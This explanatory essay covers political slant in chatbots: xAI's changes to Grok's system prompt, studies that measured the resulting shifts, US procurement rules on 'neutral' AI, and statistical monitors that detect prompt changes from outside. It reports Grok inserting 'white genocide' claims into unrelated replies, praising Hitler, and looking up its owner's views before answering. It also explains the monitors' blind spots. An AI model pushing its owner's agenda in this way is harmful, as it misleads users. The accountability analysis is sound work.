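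Choosing a chatbot's sources does not guarantee the slant of its answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network, which cited only a handful of conservative outlets. The chatbot still scored left of centre on two political quizzes.

### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk has promoted Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to what he calls "woke AI". He blames the training data when Grok gives liberal answers. "The right doesn't write very much!" he wrote in a July 2025 post quoted by Maginative.

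In February 2025, users found that somebody had instructed Grok to suppress criticism of Musk and Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval.

Somebody changed Grok's instructions again at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began telling people on X, whatever they had asked, about "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans face a campaign of extermination. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, which led her to think someone had hard-coded the answer (Newsday, 2025). Musk had often made similar claims, which the South African government denies.

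Nearly two days later, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop staff from changing them without review. The explanation may well be true, but outsiders could not check it. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) points out that the altered prompt never became public.

xAI made the July changes to Grok deliberately. In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing political violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. According to PolitiFact, xAI then told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) noted that the claims had to be substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

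xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" and blamed a code update made late on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The faulty instructions had told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison looked for that line in the prompts xAI had published and could not find it. Two months after promising openness, the company had left out the very text it was now blaming. Willison suggested publishing each new prompt automatically.

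Users noticed that Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering. When one user asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it consulted Musk's posts first, SpaceDaily reported. The published prompt contained no instruction to do this, and even a complete prompt would not have explained it. xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), said the model inferred that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. The company added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis".

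### How far Grok's answers moved

The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under each of its successive prompts. Between May and 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

The count alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. The smallest majority that fits the description is 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left. With that split, chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the right about one time in six. The individual answers are stronger evidence. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose in May but named the left in July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

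The Times also tested a version for businesses that ran without the public bot's instructions, and found its answers much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Musk's defenders could say that the prompts only corrected a leftward lean in the training data. The test is evidence against that defence, but it is not decisive, because readers in other studies thought ChatGPT and Gemini leaned left too.

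The clearest sign of an owner's influence is an exchange over one of Grok's answers. Grok had told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that the next day's version named low fertility rates instead.

By October 2026 the newest Grok leaned strongly to the right on at least one test. Convovo, a research group, asked two models to name the candidate a voter should choose in each of 479 American elections and told them not to hedge. It asked about each election three times, through the developer API, with web search on. This table uses counts from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

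| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so few ordinary users would have seen such endorsements. With search off and the candidates listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, and GPT did so in 43. The test cannot show intent either. GPT was even more lopsided than Grok, and nobody has produced an instruction for it to favour Democrats.

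Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers had not written and could not read. These may have been just instructions for using the search tool. xAI still had a public collection of prompts in 2026, but customers could not have learned from it what those tokens contained.

### The US government as a customer

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Vendors may disclose a system prompt, specifications or test results to show what judgments they have built into a model.

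The Office of Management and Budget told agencies that December to write these principles into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, then drafted a standard clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that seriously objected to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Around the start of October 2026, the GSA issued a version that agencies could use at once, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its own guidance to purchasing officials (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

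The government has a reasonable case. Most models leaned left in the tests, and even Democratic readers noticed it. Google's Gemini also produced racially diverse pictures of Nazis and America's founders, possibly because Google overcorrected for racial bias. A civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarise public comments needs one that treats both sides alike, and taxpayers of both parties pay for it.

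The problem is that the buyer defines neutrality. Brookings points out that the order's examples of ideological bias include "transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". All four are politically disputed, and the list contains no conservative equivalents. Republicans would hardly accept the same clause from a Democratic president who listed "border invasion" and "election fraud". Letting vendors comply by disclosing their prompts is much easier to defend, because disclosure is equally useful whoever is in office.

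A company might also retrain the model everyone uses in order to keep one large customer. Brookings found no sign of this in late 2025, when it compared chatbots' quiz answers with results from 2024. The mainstream models still leaned left. Only Grok had moved noticeably to the right, and only on one of the two quizzes. The other classed it as an "establishment liberal". But the order was only months old, and the contract clauses did not yet exist.

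Officials can also apply pressure without a contract. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users. In a hostile opinion piece, *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Musk is the owner who was actually caught doing this.

### Older safeguards and their AI equivalents

The Associated Press had clients of every party, who could cancel if its reports favored one side. AI developers also sell to both sides, and in 2025 xAI's business customers got a more neutral Grok than the public did on X. But chatbot users read their answers alone, unlike newspaper editors, who all read the same dispatch. The Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory moves answers slightly towards each user's side, which gives customers less reason to complain. Musk can also afford to lose subscribers,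 which the AP's managers could not.

A protected appointment, like a chief statistician's, would put a model's political instructions under someone the owner cannot dismiss. No major developer has announced such a post. Anthropic comes closest with a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors, but the trust does not rule on the model's answers. xAI promised that staff would review each change to the instructions, but this does little to restrain Musk because the reviewers work for him. Even a fixed term set by law did not protect the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics from dismissal.

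Statistical agencies announce release dates in advance so that nobody can time the news to their advantage. An AI developer could likewise announce changes to its system's political instructions a week ahead and publish the system's answers to a standard set of questions under the old and new versions. xAI gave no such notice when it changed Grok's prompt at least three times between 6 and 15 July 2025. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, because a developer should not have to wait a week to stop a chatbot from praising Hitler. In an emergency, the developer could publish the change the same day and explain it afterwards.

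Wikipedia keeps a public record of its disputes. In May 2025, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few big AI companies to publish their system prompts, and xAI invited comments on every change. Readers can see what xAI changed, but the company does not have to answer objections or give its reasons. Musk's own posts are the best public record of the reasons for several of Grok's changes. A chatbot also has no single article for people to argue over, so a useful record would have to cover disputes about its instructions or about its answers to a fixed sample of questions.

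xAI has done more to publish dated corrections than one might expect. Its statements about the May and July incidents gave the time of each faulty change and a cause. But Grok's "white genocide" replies disappeared from X, whereas PolitiFact keeps the old version of a corrected article available. A developer could go further than a newspaper by using its records to notify everyone who had received a bad answer. That works for a clear failure, such as a false claim inserted by an employee, but is much harder for a slight slant spread over millions of different answers, none of them false.

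### Catching a change from outside

All these safeguards need the company's cooperation, but outsiders can detect some changes without it. Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test that uses only a model's answers. A monitor asks a set of questions several times, stores the answers, and asks them again later. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averages the lists for each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the old and new answers to each question many times and counts how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much as the real ones.

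Suppose one question has three old answers and three new ones. The six answers can form two batches of three in 20 ways, and swapping the batches does not change how similar they are. Even a dramatic change would therefore match 2 of the 20 arrangements, or 10 per cent, which is too many to rule out chance. A second question raises the number of arrangements to 20 × 20 = 400, and the matching share can fall to 0.5 per cent.

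The researchers tried the test on GPT and Claude models with prompts that secretly favoured a religion or a conspiracy theory. The test distinguished changed from unchanged prompts in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. It was also right in all 50 comparisons using Grok 4's real prompt and a version the researchers had edited to favour conservative Christianity. But that was a single, heavy-handed edit, and the researchers did not test changes made through training or search.

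The method is also too sensitive. Even a typing error in a prompt can trigger an alarm. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a monitor that checked 20 subjects a day would raise about one false alarm a day even if nothing had changed. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more subtle changes. People, preferably a politically balanced panel, would still have to read the answers to see whether a real change had favoured one side.

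Regular, large-scale monitoring is practical. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Some answers changed abruptly, and MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* notes that not all of these changes coincided with a known update.

A monitor has to test the product people use, because Convovo got endorsements from models whose apps refused to give any. It should also compare new answers with a fixed baseline, because comparing them with the previous week's might never catch a company that tilts its model a little each week. Even then, a model that has leaned the same way since its release will pass every time, because the test detects only changes.
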